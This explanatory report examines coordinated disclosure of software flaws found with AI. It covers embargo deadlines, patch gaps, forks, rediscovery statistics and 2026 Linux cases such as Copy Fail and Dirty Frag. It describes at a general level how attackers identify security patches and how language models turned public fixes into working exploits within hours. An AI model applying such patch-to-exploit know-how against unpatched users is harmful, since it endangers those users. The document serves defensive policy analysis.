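# Coordinated disclosure of software flaws found with AI: deadlines, forked code and attacks before the fix

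## How a software flaw is reported, kept secret and repaired

In coordinated disclosure, someone who finds a security flaw in a program tells its maintainers privately and agrees with them on when the public will learn of it. A security flaw, or vulnerability, is a mistake that lets someone do what the program should prevent, such as reading another user's messages or creating money from nothing. An exploit is code or input that makes use of the flaw. An embargo is the agreed period of secrecy. Many finders attach a disclosure deadline to it, a date on which they will publish whether or not a fix exists.

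The custom took shape when a specialist needed days or weeks to find a serious flaw or work out an attack from someone else's repair. Language models have shortened both tasks. According to The Decoder's *AI turns patches into working exploits in 30 minutes*, Himanshu Anand, a firewall security analyst at Cloudflare, turned the published repairs to React, a widely used web framework, into a working exploit in 30 minutes with a model's help. Testing and installing repairs still takes far longer. This gap is especially costly in cryptocurrencies, because anyone can read and copy the code they run on and victims can rarely reverse a theft.

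### One flaw, seven dates

In *How Open Should Open Source Be?*, Barth, Li and colleagues (2011) traced how an ordinary flaw is handled in Firefox, Mozilla's open-source web browser, and judged the process typical of many open projects. Someone who finds a flaw reports it in Bugzilla, Mozilla's bug tracker, where Mozilla restricts the page to a small security team. A developer writes a patch, a set of lines to delete from the program and lines to replace them, and colleagues review it. The developer then adds the patch to the main code repository, which is public. Once the automated tests pass, developers copy the patch into the release branches, the versions from which Mozilla builds what users run, and a release manager ships an update. Mozilla usually announces the flaw on the same day, but occasionally some weeks later. The browser fetches the update and the user installs it.

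Seven dates describe this route, and they make one case comparable with another. Some are much easier to establish than others.

| Date | What happens | How well outsiders can know it |
|---|---|---|
| Found | Someone recognises the flaw | Only from the finder's own account |
| Reported | The maintainers receive a description | From the finder's or maintainers' timeline |
| Fix written | A working repair exists, often in private | Often only from the maintainers |
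| Fix visible | The changed code reaches a place outsiders can read | Precisely, from the repository's timestamps |
| Fix released | Users can get a repaired version | Precisely, from the release notice |
| Fix installed | Users run the repaired version | Roughly: it is a spread of dates, and some users never get there |
| First attack | Someone uses the flaw to do harm | Only as the earliest attack anyone noticed |

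The first attack can come at any point in the sequence. A flaw that attackers use, or could use, before a fix is available is called a zero-day. The patch gap is the time between a fix becoming visible and users installing it. For Firefox, this included a wait for Mozilla to release the fix and a wait for users to update. Mozilla shipped 12 security updates carrying 125 security patches during the year or so that Firefox 3 was current, so a finished repair could be public for weeks before any ordinary user had it. The wait after release was shorter. Barth and colleagues estimated that it averaged 3.4 days among the 80% of users who updated soonest. Uptake slowed sharply after about ten days and levelled off near 80%.

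### Who does what

The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University has long acted as a go-between when software flaws are reported. Its *The CERT Guide to CVD in a Nutshell* describes the usual roles in coordinated vulnerability disclosure (CVD). The finder discovers the flaw and normally reports it as well. The maintainer checks the report and writes the fix. CERT/CC calls the maintainer the "vendor", a term that fits companies better than small groups of volunteers. The operator, which CERT/CC calls the "deployer", runs the software and has to install the fix. There is often a distributor between maintainer and operator, such as the Debian project, which packages other people's programs and passes them on. Engineers call the project where code originates "upstream" and everyone who takes code from it "downstream".

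A coordinator helps when the finder cannot reach the maintainers, when the two sides disagree, or when one flaw affects many products. Many countries have a national coordinator. The coordinator CERT/CC first analyses a report and may decline it for low severity or lack of time. If it accepts the report, it contacts the maintainers and plans to publish a notice, typically 45 days after the first attempt at contact.

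Every recipient has to start with triage: checking whether a report is real, new and serious. This takes more effort than it sounds. Under the rules in the Linux kernel documentation's *Security bugs*, a reporter must name the affected versions and supply a way to reproduce the problem, and the kernel's developers note there that most reports to their security team concern ordinary bugs. (The kernel is the core of the Linux operating system.)

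When an embargo ends, a security advisory is published, which describes the flaw and points to the repaired version. The finder, maintainer and coordinator may each publish one. A CVE number, from the public list called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, identifies the same flaw in all these notices. CVE-2026-45585, for example, refers to a flaw in a Microsoft product. Organisations called CVE Numbering Authorities assign the numbers, and many of them are vendors numbering flaws in their own products. Under CERT/CC's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, the center assigns a number itself if no affected vendor is a numbering authority, if a vendor that is one declines, or if several vendors cannot tell which of them should assign it.

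Whether a flaw has a CVE number is a poor guide to how urgently it needs repair. The kernel package that Debian (2026) issued on 30 July included upstream repairs both with and without CVE numbers. That month, subscribers to the oss-security mailing list were discussing 432 Linux kernel CVEs. One subscriber, Jan Schaumann, concluded that ranking individual kernel changes by priority was no longer feasible (quoted in Alsawaf, 2026).

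### Three customs and their defenders

Full disclosure means publishing everything to everyone at once. Its supporters argue, in the fair summary given by Google's *Rebooting Responsible Disclosure* (2010), that attackers may already be using the flaw, so people need to know now to protect themselves, and that publicity makes vendors hurry. In 2000 the security site SecurityFocus often posted exploits while its staff were still trying to contact the vendor, Government Technology reported. A reader commenting on Google's post objected that an early warning helps only administrators who understand it and can change their settings without testing first. That objection is strongest for consumer software, where most people can only wait for an update. Some researchers still publish first. In May 2026 Microsoft complained that six flaws in its products had become public before patches were ready,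 according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Microsoft Condemns "Uncoordinated" Zero Day Disclosures*.

Defenders of coordinated disclosure also want to protect users, but they oppose announcing a flaw before a fix exists because attackers learn of it too and can usually do more with the information than users can. The weakness of this approach is that vendors may delay the fix. Google's researchers had let vendors set the timetable for over a decade, and many fixes took more than six months while some never came, according to Google Project Zero (2019). Frustration with these delays led to Project Zero, a Google team that hunts for flaws in widely used software.

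The third custom is silent fixing, in which developers repair the flaw at once, in public, without mentioning its security consequences. Linus Torvalds, who leads the development of Linux, defended it in a series of emails in July 2008. Torvalds (2008) considered fixing a bug to be the same as "disclosing" it, and he thought embargoes did not work. He also argued that labelling security fixes would mislead people, because developers often do not realise that a bug has security consequences, and anyone who installed only the labelled fixes would miss the rest. His most practical reason was that most people run a distributor's kernel, which would get the fix a week or two later, so publicising the flaw on the day of the repair would mainly help attackers.

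Tiago Assumpcao, one of Torvalds's correspondents, replied that people do nothing about a problem they have not heard of, and that a fix released without a warning may never reach distributors and users. Torvalds answered that distributors should do their own tracking. Both arguments still have merit. The kernel's current rules lean towards Torvalds's view. Developers prefer to release a fix as soon as it is ready, and will hold it back for at most 7 days, or 14 in exceptional cases. This period starts when the fix exists, whereas most other disclosure deadlines run from the report.

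### How 90 days became usual

Deadlines began as a compromise between immediate publication and open-ended secrecy. In October 2000, CERT/CC (2000) announced that it would publish the flaws reported to it after 45 days, whether or not a patch was available, with exceptions for unusual cases. It argued that finders who see no prospect of responsible publication often publish flaws themselves to force the vendor to act. In 2010, Google suggested a 60-day deadline for critical flaws only.

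Project Zero, which Google launched in 2014, gave every vendor 90 days and enforced the limit. In January 2015 it published unrepaired flaws in Microsoft and Apple products, one of them two days before Microsoft's patch. eWeek's *Software Flaw Disclosure Deadlines Raise Vendor-Researcher Tensions* records the quarrel that followed. The next month Google (2015) extended the 90-day policy to all its researchers and added a 14-day grace period for vendors that had already set a release date. It called 90 days middle-of-the-road. CERT/CC allowed 45 days, Yahoo 90, and the Zero Day Initiative, which buys flaws from researchers, 120. Google also invited other finders to copy its policy word for word. It chose the number by judging what vendors could manage, and offered no estimate of how soon an attacker would find the same flaw.

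Vendors learned to meet the 90-day deadline. Of the first 154 Project Zero flaws that vendors fixed, 85% were fixed within 90 days. By 2020 the share of reports fixed in time was 97.7%, according to Willis (2020), and by July 2025 Project Zero had published only 95 of 2,131 flaws without a patch. These figures have no control group, though the contrast with the previous decade is large. The bigger limitation is that they measure whether vendors released a fix, not whether users installed it. The policy in Willis (2021) holds back technical details for another 30 days after a timely fix to give users time to install it.

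### When the repair is a public text

A company that sells closed software can keep both the flaw and the repair secret until the update ships. An open-source project works in public, so anyone can read its repair, often before users have it. If a patch adds a check on an input's size, a reader learns which input the old program failed to check, and where.

Developers usually hoped that attackers would not spot the security patches among all the others. Firefox received an average of 38.6 patches a day, of which 0.34 repaired a security flaw. Barth and colleagues tested how well the other patches hid these repairs. Patch descriptions regularly carried a bug number that anyone could look up in Bugzilla, and if the bug's page was locked, the bug was a security flaw. On 260 of 300 days, this lookup alone identified a fresh security patch. Mozilla had begun to disguise the descriptions, so the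 researchers also trained an off-the-shelf classifier on the remaining information: the patch's author, its size, the kind of file, the part of the program and the time of day. An attacker who read the classifier's top two picks each day would have gained 148 extra days of exposure over a 229-day period. Reading two random patches a day would still have gained more than two months.

The study measured how quickly someone could spot a repair, but not how long it would take to turn it into an attack. Anand's half-hour with React suggests that, in at least one case, this second step no longer gives defenders much time. Barth and colleagues advised projects to keep security patches in a private branch, open only to trusted testers, until release day. Finders have instead changed their rules. Google Project Zero regards a public source patch as usually equivalent to disclosure, even if it isn't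 labelled as a security fix. The security company VulnCheck treats any published patch the same way under its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*.

### Two kinds of fork, and where the copies are

A code fork is a separately maintained copy of an open project's source code. It gets the original's later repairs only if someone carries them over. In cryptocurrency, "fork" can also mean a change to the rules of a running blockchain, the shared ledger behind a cryptocurrency, which many computers check independently against the same rules. A soft fork narrows what is valid, so old software still accepts the new blocks of transactions. A hard fork changes the rules so that old software no longer follows the chain.

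One group can make both kinds of fork by copying Bitcoin's code, changing the rules and launching a new coin. An old flaw can survive unnoticed in a code fork. A soft or hard fork may itself be the repair, but it works only once enough operators have switched.

A single flaw in an original project reaches its users by several routes:

```
ORIGINAL PROJECT (upstream): maintainers write the fix
  |
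  +-- OLD VERSIONS still in use
  |     someone rewrites the fix for the older code (a backport)
  |
  +-- PACKAGED COPIES (Debian and other distributors)
  |     the distributor adds the fix and ships a new package;
  |     operators install it
  |
  +-- CODE FORKS
        the fork's maintainers notice the fix, adapt it, release it
          |
          +-- the fork's own old versions, packages and forks:
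              the same steps again
```

Whether a copy contains the flaw depends on when its maintainers took the code. Theodore Tso, another kernel developer in the 2008 exchange with Torvalds, gave the example of a distributor still shipping Linux 2.6.18, which did not need the fix for a flaw introduced in 2.6.24 and gone by 2.6.25. A copy is dangerous if its maintainers took the code while the flaw was present and then stopped following the original. Willis (2025) calls the delay between an upstream fix and its adoption downstream the "upstream patch gap", and counts a flaw as fixed only when the user has installed the update. The fix is released and installed on different dates for each copy, but if the original is open source, it becomes visible on the same day for all of them, and an attacker can start work on every copy that day.

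### What a long embargo takes for granted

Keeping a flaw secret for two or three months relies on four assumptions. Anand's list of assumptions behind the 90-day window is narrower. It covers how quickly rival finders, vendors and attackers act, but omits leaks and slow installation of fixes.

Coordinated disclosure relies on the assumption that few others will find the flaw while it is secret. If someone else has a 0.1% chance of finding it on any given day, the chance over 90 days is about 9%; at 1% a day, it is about 60%. (These rates are illustrative, and the true ones are hard to measure.) Linux kernel developers have already dropped the assumption for bugs found with AI assistance. Since May 2026, they have used the kernel's documentation to tell anyone who finds such a bug to treat it as public, because several researchers keep finding the same bugs at about the same time, often on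 the same day.

A fix reveals little before users have it. Firefox's locked bug pages had already undermined this by 2011, without any help from language models.

People told about a flaw before publication are expected to keep it secret. CERT/CC may inform vendors, outside experts, its sponsors and operators of critical infrastructure early, but it warns in its guide that a leak becomes more likely with more parties and a longer embargo. Google Project Zero does not share reports with third parties by default, because it has seen leaks and slower patches when others did so. As a result, distributors and maintainers of forked code who are not told early cannot prepare.

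Not all users install fixes promptly. About a fifth of Firefox's users had not installed an update when uptake levelled off, even though the browser fetched updates automatically. Operators who must test a new version and restart a service will probably be slower, and users of a code fork cannot install a fix until someone adds it to the fork.

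## Duplicate discoveries: how often two finders reach the same flaw

The assumption that few others will find a flaw during its embargo is hard to test, because people who find one and keep quiet leave no record. Researchers call a second, independent find "rediscovery". Two teams tried to measure it in 2017, before language models were finding flaws. Their yearly estimates differ by a factor of two to four, and their 90-day estimates by a factor of more than ten.

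### Two measurements from 2017

In *Taking Stock*, Herr, Schneier and Morris (2017) used the bug records of four open-source projects to count how many flaws of high or critical severity at least two different parties had reported. For OpenSSL, an encryption library, they also included flaws of medium severity.

| Software | Period | Flaws | With a second finder | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 2009–2017 | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
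| Android | 2015–2016 | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| Firefox | 2012–2016 | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| OpenSSL | 2014–2016 | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |
| All four | 2009–2017 | 2,679 | 340 | 12.7% |

When two finders reached the same flaw, the second tended to do so soon after the first. In Chrome, 6.9% of flaws had a second finder within a month and 9.5% within three months. In Android, the figures were 13.9% and 20.2%.

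These counts miss some duplicates and include some false ones. Few people bother to report a flaw once its fix is public, so the records mostly miss anyone who finds it later. Some projects also fail to note duplicates. Two groups found the OpenSSL flaw Heartbleed within days of each other in 2014, but OpenSSL's records credit only one. Some bounty hunters submit the same flaw under several names, which inflates the count. The count in the first version of the paper was also too high because Google's automated testing system had filed duplicates of its own reports. After checking by hand, the researchers cut the Chrome and Firefox rates by about three percentage points. They still thought their estimates were more likely too low than too high.

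*Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017), a study from the US research institute RAND Corporation, measured how often outsiders found and published flaws that a private company's researchers had found and kept secret. The company, which the study calls BUSBY, provided data on 207 exploits. Ablon and Bogart divided 2002–2016 into intervals and, after each one, removed the flaws that had become public. The median share removed was 5.76% with yearly intervals and 0.87% with 90-day intervals. Over the full 14 years, outsiders found and published about 40% of the flaws.

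Much of the disagreement comes from what each team counted. Professionals had already turned BUSBY's flaws into working exploits, and about 60% of those flaws were in closed software. The flaws in *Taking Stock* were in popular open-source programs, where bounties attract many searchers. Herr and colleagues counted any two parties who reported the same flaw, while Ablon and Bogart counted only matches between one company and the public. Neither count would include a match between two intelligence agencies that secretly held the same flaw.

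The RAND figure depends heavily on the choice of statistic. In a small stock, many short intervals pass without a discovery, which lowers the median; with 30-day intervals it was zero. Ablon and Bogart also ran a survival analysis on the 127 exploits with usable dates. They estimated a mean life of 6.9 years and judged that a constant risk of discovery fitted the data reasonably well. That risk is about 13% a year, more than twice the much-quoted 5.7% and close to the 12.7% in *Taking Stock*. Some of the gap between the two RAND figures probably arises because the yearly count included exploits whose status was unknown. Even so, 5.7% may be too low for BUSBY's own stock.

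Hanno Böck, on the blog hboeck, judged the RAND data too weak to support any conclusion about collisions. Outsiders can't check the data, BUSBY had an interest in the result, and it had withheld 20 to 30 sensitive bugs. Böck's main objection was that the study used public finders as a stand-in for hostile ones, which Ablon and Bogart themselves call a weak assumption. This criticism is fair, and it also applies to *Taking Stock*, whose data are open but likewise cover only people who report what they find.

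### Reports of duplicates in 2026

Himanshu Anand's case against the 90-day window draws on a flaw in an online shop, the React repairs and two flaws in Linux. In April 2026, according to The Decoder, Anand told the shop that anyone could complete a purchase for zero dollars, and learned that ten other people had reported the same flaw in the previous six weeks. Anand asked how many more had found it and kept quiet. That depends on the share of finders who keep quiet, which nobody knows. Eleven reports imply about 0.1 silent finders if one finder in a hundred keeps quiet, and about 1.2 if one in ten does.

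This is an anecdote that Anand chose to make a point. The flaw was also unusually simple. The shop's server did not check that a payment confirmation was genuine. Anand assumed that the other reporters had used language models too, but did not show that they had.

Anand's Linux example is harder to classify. Hyunwoo Kim, a security researcher, had agreed on a five-day embargo with Linux distributors for a flaw called Dirty Frag, and outsiders published details within hours. The Decoder describes this as independent discovery. But Anand says Kim had already submitted patches publicly, so the outsiders may have learned of the flaw from those patches.

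Willy Tarreau, a long-standing Linux kernel maintainer quoted by Willison (2026), said that duplicate reports had never happened before but now came daily. He said the kernel's security list received two or three reports a week about two years earlier and five to ten a day in early 2026. Most of the new reports were correct. In May Linus Torvalds complained of "enormous duplication", which he blamed on different people using the same tools (Slashdot, *Linus Torvalds*). Lang (2026), writing from the cryptography team at Red Hat, a Linux distributor, reported in *Coordinated Disclosure in the LLM Age* that several independent groups using language models had sent in the same flaw while it was under embargo.

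None of the three gave duplicates as a share of all reports, so their accounts can't be compared with the 12.7% from 2017. Higher volume alone could also have made duplicates common, even if any two reports were no more likely to match than before. Reports to the kernel list rose about twentyfold, and the number of possible pairs grows with the square of that, about four-hundredfold. For someone relying on an embargo, though, the danger is much the same whether it comes from more searchers or from searchers who are more alike.

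ROI AI (2026), a vendor of AI analysis, dissented in the same mailing-list thread as Lang, saying it had sent about a dozen reports to one large project and heard of no duplicates. Bachmeyer (2026) replied that many projects now discard AI-generated reports without answering, so hearing of no duplicates is weak evidence that there were none.

A few duplicate discoveries are publicly documented. Garrity's *Observations on Anthropic's Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger* examines a public list of flaws that the AI company Anthropic had reported. Several appeared to have been fixed before Anthropic reported them, which suggests that someone else had found them first, although the maintainers may have found them on their own. In one case, the security company AISLE had found an OpenSSL flaw and supplied a fix well before Anthropic's report. Another security company, Wiz, separately found the PHP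 flaws whose embargo broke in October 2026.

### How far models find the same flaws

Experiments, unlike bug trackers, can control what each finder sees. *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) tested whether ten cheaper models could find 95 published flaws that AISLE's AI system had already found. Each model examined the vulnerable code four times. The best model found 65 of the flaws. DeepSeek V4 Flash, an open-weight model (one that anyone can download and run), found 62.

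After a short briefing on the code, all ten models found the same 21 flaws, and all missed another 11. Eighteen of the 21 were in web applications written in JavaScript or PHP, while nine of the 11 were in programs written in C. But the researchers had told each model which files to examine, never more than seven, so the results show how likely a second find is once someone looks in the right place, not how often someone will look there.

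Models often missed harder flaws, even with several attempts. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) tested three publicly available models on six bugs linked to Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that the company used to search for flaws, giving each model 18 attempts. GPT-5.5 found the intended bug five times, Claude Opus 4.7 once and Kimi K2 never. Stronger models have come out since the paper appeared in May, so these rates are probably out of date, though the difference between easy and hard flaws may last longer.

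Torvalds considers bugs found by AI "pretty much by definition not secret", according to Tom's Hardware. The two experiments suggest that he is right about some flaws and quite wrong about others.

In *PROBE*, Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) had ten models search 20 whole repositories for bugs of every kind, not only security flaws. A panel of AI judges, checked against a human grader, accepted about 85% of sampled findings as real. Yet the best run found only 20.8% of the bugs that maintainers fixed over the following 18 months. The models reported similar kinds of bug to one another, but these differed from the kinds that maintainers fixed. Among bugs of the same type, repeated runs of one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, overlapped with each other about six times as much as with the maintainers' fixes. If security flaws follow the same pattern, ordinary maintenance will leave unfixed many of the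 flaws that AI is most likely to find.

### The chance of a second find

A simple model turns these rates into a risk for an embargo of a given length. Suppose that other people find a flaw at a constant average rate of r per day. Divide T days into n short slices. The chance that nobody finds the flaw in one slice is about 1 − rT/n, so the chance that nobody finds it in any slice is (1 − rT/n)ⁿ. As the slices get shorter, this approaches exp(−rT). The chance that at least one other person finds the flaw is therefore:

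```
P = 1 − exp(−rT)
```

| Assumed pace of rediscovery | Chance within 90 days |
|---|---|
| 5.7% a year, RAND's headline figure | about 1.4% |
| 20% a year, a little below the Android figure | about 5.4% |
| 50% in 30 days, an assumption for a flaw that AI finds easily | 87.5% |

In the last row, the flaw has to stay hidden through three 30-day periods, and the chance of that is 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5, or 12.5%. Keeping a flaw secret for 90 days looks like a modest risk at the two older rates, but it usually fails at the assumed rate.

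The danger changes once a fix becomes visible, because an attacker can then work from the fix. Let r now be the daily rate at which someone prepares an attack while the flaw is secret, for F days. Let m be the higher rate while the fix is visible but not yet installed, for G days. The chance that an attack is ready before the user has the fix is:

```
P = 1 − exp(−(rF + mG))
```

This example assumes a secret period of F = 60 days with a daily rate of r = 0.01, and a visible period of G = 14 days with a daily rate of m = 0.1. The secret period adds 0.6 to the exponent and the visible period adds 1.4, which gives a chance of 86.5%. Halving the secret period saves 30 days and lowers the chance to 81.7%. Halving the visible period instead saves only seven days but lowers the chance to 72.7%.

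That result depends on whether rF or mG is larger. With these numbers, a day saved after the fix appears is worth ten days saved before it. Publishing a fix 30 days sooner would do no good if the rush left users waiting three days longer to install it. If r rises to about 0.023 a day, almost exactly the "50% in 30 days" pace, halving either period helps equally. Above that rate, shortening the secret period helps more. So arguments about deadlines are partly about how easily others can find the particular flaw, and a single number for all flaws will be wrong for many of them.

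### Where the simple model fails

*Taking Stock* reports figures that don't fit a constant rate of rediscovery. About 10.2% of Chrome flaws had a second finder within a year. At a constant rate, 2.6% would have had one within 90 days, but 9.5% had one by three months. For Android, a constant rate predicts about 6% over the same period, but the observed figure was 20.2%. Part of the mismatch arises because duplicates stop appearing in the records once a fix is out. The other likely reason is that some flaws are much easier to find than others.

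Suppose that one flaw in ten is easy to find, with a 50% chance of rediscovery every 30 days, and that each of the other nine has a 1% chance per year. A second finder would then reach about 9% of all the flaws within 90 days and 11% within a year, close to what Herr and colleagues saw in Chrome. A 90-day embargo would probably fail for the easy flaws and be fairly safe for the rest, a difference that the averages don't show.

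On the same assumptions, a duplicate report in the first month makes it more than 98% likely that the flaw is easy to find. This supports Bachmeyer's suggestion that maintainers could treat a duplicate as a signal to drop the embargo and hurry. It is harder to tell in advance which flaws are easy to find. Ablon and Bogart found no significant difference in lifetime by type of flaw, platform or source-code access, though their 127 exploits may have been too few to reveal one. Duplicate rates did vary with severity in figures that Bugcrowd, a bounty company, gave Herr and colleagues. Of its most severe flaws, 16.9% had duplicates, compared with 28.1% in the next tier down.

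Finders who use the same model are not independent either. For *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), researchers ran each model five times on the same JavaScript code. Of 158 known flaws that a model found at least once, it found 134 in all five runs, but nearly half of its additional reports appeared in only one run. *How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (2026) reports similar results for several models, with a single run typically finding between 68% and 91% of the security flaws that the same model found in two runs. A hundred people using one model may therefore all find an easy flaw in the same week and all miss a hard one. The release of a new model could also raise the rate suddenly, which a constant r cannot represent.

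Models differ widely in how many bugs they find in the same code. *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries* (2026) gave seven models equal budgets to search the core of Windows. The strongest found 116 distinct bugs and the weakest found four. Each model inspected between 47% and 89% of the functions where at least one of the seven found a bug, so many of them read the faulty code without noticing the fault.

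The largest uncertainty is the second finder's intent. As Bachmeyer put it, an honest second finder sends a duplicate report, and a hostile one produces an attack. Duplicate counts therefore measure only the honest group. Suppose that 50% of easy flaws get a second finder within 30 days, but only one finder in 50 would attack. The chance that anyone finds such a flaw again within 90 days is then 87.5%, but the chance that an attacker does is about 4%. If one finder in ten would attack, the chance that an attacker finds it is about 19%. An honest second finder has not agreed to the embargo, though, and may still cut it short by publishing sooner.

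Known attacks on flaws found with AI are rare so far. Patrick Garrity of VulnCheck counted 1,061 such flaws in the first half of 2026 and confirmed attacks on 14 of them, or 1.3%, which Joos (2026) notes is about the same rate as for flaws in general. The count includes only detected attacks, and attackers may yet use some of the other flaws. Still, the low rate is evidence against the idea that whenever two researchers find the same flaw, a criminal has found it too.

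An attacker who finds a flaw also has to build an exploit for it. BUSBY's researchers took a median of 22 days to turn a flaw into a fully working exploit. Anand's React experiment suggests that language models have cut this to hours for at least some flaws. If so, attackers have gained about three weeks on those flaws, even if they find them no faster than before.

### Could defenders use up the easy flaws?

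Heavy duplication can also be encouraging. If independent finders keep reaching the same flaws, there may not be many of that kind left, and each repair leaves fewer for an attacker to find. Ecologists use the same logic to estimate animal populations from repeated captures. If two teams each find 50 flaws and 25 of them are the same, the estimated total is 50 × 50 / 25, or 100. If only one is the same, the estimate is 2,500. Two teams using the same AI model will overlap more than independent teams would, so this method will underestimate the total.

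Security researchers were arguing about how many undiscovered flaws software contains long before language models. In *Is Finding Security Holes a Good Idea* (2005), Eric Rescorla doubted that finding and patching flaws was worth much in the long run. Ablon and Bogart contrast Bruce Schneier, who considered flaws plentiful, with the security analyst Dan Geer, who thought them scarce enough for the US government to buy up the market. Andy Ozment's Cambridge dissertation offered some evidence for scarcity, at least in carefully maintained code. He found signs that the discovery rate for flaws in the OpenBSD operating system was falling, and strong anecdotal evidence that independent finders reached the same flaws.

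If AI searches remove the flaws that are easy to find, the remaining ones will have low rediscovery rates, and a long embargo will make more sense for them than for the flaws being found now. But maintainers have to fix the easy ones first. Paina and colleagues estimate that, at the current pace, more than two-thirds of the valid bugs their agents reported would remain unfixed for at least a decade. Developers also keep adding code, and a stronger model may make some of today's hard flaws easy to find.

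Any exhaustion of easy flaws would also happen separately in each codebase. A fork that has stopped taking fixes keeps its easy flaws after they are fixed in the original.

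## Linux, cohttp and Firefox: fixes that were public before users had them

A public fix is more dangerous the longer users wait for the repaired version and the faster someone can turn the fix into an attack. The best evidence from 2026 on both comes from the Linux kernel, a small web library called cohttp, and Firefox.

### Copy Fail: a fix that distributors overlooked

Copy Fail, a flaw in the Linux kernel since 2017, let any ordinary user of a Linux machine take over as its administrator. Taeyang Lee, a researcher at the security company Theori, found it with Xint Code, Theori's AI tool for analysing source code, and told the kernel's security team on 23 March 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine. Xint Code's *Copy Fail* reports that the scan took about an hour. That figure doesn't include the work of Lee, whom Theori credits with the initial insight into the part of the kernel where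 the flaw lay, as Borecraft (2026) notes.

The kernel's CVE team gave the flaw a number on 22 April. The team assigns numbers only after a fix is in a release, so a repaired kernel existed by then. Theori published the flaw with a working exploit on 29 April. Two days later, according to The Hacker News (2026), the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency added it to its catalogue of flaws under attack. Those two days don't show how fast anyone can build an exploit, because Theori had just published one. The first attacks may have been limited, since Borecraft reports that Microsoft initially saw preliminary testing.

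Accounts differ on whether Linux distributors had patches ready in time. CyberScoop reported that major distributors had issued patches before Theori published. But in Wilson (2026), *How the CopyFail disclosure went sideways*, two members of Theori, Brian Pak and Andrew Wesie, discuss why the exploit came out before distributors had their patches ready. The second account is more credible because Theori had no reason to invent a story that reflects badly on itself.

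Greg Kroah-Hartman, who maintains the stable versions of the kernel, was puzzled that distributors had missed the fix for Copy Fail. His colleagues had given the flaw a severity score, which they rarely do. Solar Designer (2026), in *CVE-2026-31431*, checked whether a distributor could have used the score as a warning. Kernel developers had scored 168 flaws on the same Saturday, four days before Theori published. Copy Fail got 7.8 out of 10, and the others ranged from 7.1 to 9.8.

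The written description didn't help either, because the CVE team had copied it from the developer's note on the change. That note described the fix as removing needless complexity and didn't mention that the flaw let a user become administrator. Kroah-Hartman conceded that such descriptions are sometimes "horrid", but said that copying was the only way to handle so many. In 2008 Tiago Assumpcao had warned Linus Torvalds that a fix released without a warning might never reach distributors. With Copy Fail, distributors had a public fix, a CVE number and a score, but still didn't know that the fix was urgent.

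### Dirty Frag: an embargo that began after the fix was public

When Theori published Copy Fail, Hyunwoo Kim realised that the fix was incomplete. Kim found a related pair of flaws, now called Dirty Frag, that also let an ordinary user become administrator. The dates below come mainly from Kim's timeline, which Sunspear and Reconix reproduce.

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 29–30 April | Kim reports the flaws privately and posts proposed fixes on a public mailing list |
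| Nine hours after one of the reports | Kuan-Ting Chen independently reports the same flaw |
| 5 May | A maintainer, Steffen Klassert, adds one fix to the public networking code |
| 7 May | Kim tells Linux distributors, who agree to a five-day embargo |
| 7 May | An outsider publishes an exploit, and Kim then publishes everything |
| 12 May | The embargo was due to end |

The distributors had agreed to keep Kim's explanation and exploit secret, but the proposed fixes, which were the most useful clue to the flaw, had already been public for a week when the embargo began.

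The outsider, who posts as _SiCk, described what happened next in an email to the oss-security list, *Copy Fail 2 / Dirty Frag* (SiCk, 2026). Brad Spengler, a security developer who often points out unlabelled kernel fixes, had publicly compared Klassert's change to Copy Fail. _SiCk recalled reading the change, recognising what it repaired and writing an exploit. _SiCk had no contact with anyone under the embargo and did not know that 12 May was the agreed date, which explains why some reports wrongly treated the exploit as an independent discovery. Chen had found the flaw independently, but _SiCk worked from the fix.

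_SiCk also told iTnews that no AI was involved (*Parallel bug discovery triggers premature Linux LPE disclosure*). Dirty Frag is therefore weak evidence that language models end embargoes. An expert with a hint from another expert was enough to end this one, and Jericho estimates that hundreds of people, and probably thousands, read open-source changes in this way (*Vulnerability Embargos Are Dead*, 2026). Jericho also lists embargoes that broke before language models were good at this work. In 2023, for instance, Phoenix Technologies mistakenly published its notice about the LogoFAIL flaw eight days early.

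The early publication left distributors unprepared. Kim consulted Linux maintainers and released the full write-up at their request, according to The Record. Tok (2026) pointed out in *Another Universal Linux Local Privilege Escalation (LPE) Vulnerability* that the flaws had no CVE number at first, so automated alerts that rely on those numbers could not warn anyone. When iTnews reported the story, developers had fixed only one of the two flaws.

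Kim said that the fix of 5 May had accidentally opened another flaw, known as Fragnesia, and that it stayed open for about nine days. *Linux kernel LPE ("fragnesia", copyfail 3.0)* (Schaumann, 2026) quotes an exchange in which others on the mailing list questioned this account.

### Why quiet fixing and embargoes clash

Kim had followed the rules. A kernel fix normally goes through public review before maintainers accept it, and the distributors' private mailing list, linux-distros, requires people who find kernel flaws to wait for the fix before writing to the list. So distributors often hear about a serious flaw only after the fix is public.

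The kernel's security team does not try to close this gap. In *Precise disclosure contents for copyfail*, Kroah-Hartman (2026) explained that the team's job ends when a fix reaches Torvalds's copy of the code, and that it makes no announcements. In a later message, he said he did not want finders to contact linux-distros, because doing so "only causes more problems than it is worth". He thinks distributors should follow the stable kernel releases and take every fix.

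Distributors who followed that advice would not have to guess which fixes matter. Many instead keep older kernels and copy in selected fixes, because their customers want few changes. They need to know which fixes are urgent, but the kernel's developers deliberately avoid saying which ones are.

In *AI is Breaking Two Vulnerability Cultures*, Jeff Kaufman (jefftk, 2026) argues that AI undermines both customs. There are now more security fixes to find in public code, and checking every change with a model takes little effort. Long embargoes are no safer, since Chen reported the same flaw only nine hours after Kim did.

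Kaufman asked three models whether Klassert's change looked like a security fix, and all three answered yes. When Kaufman gave them only the altered code, without the accompanying note, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered with a definite yes, ChatGPT-Thinking 5.5 with a probable yes, and Claude Opus 4.7 with a probable no. Kaufman calls this a very quick test, with one run each and no control group.

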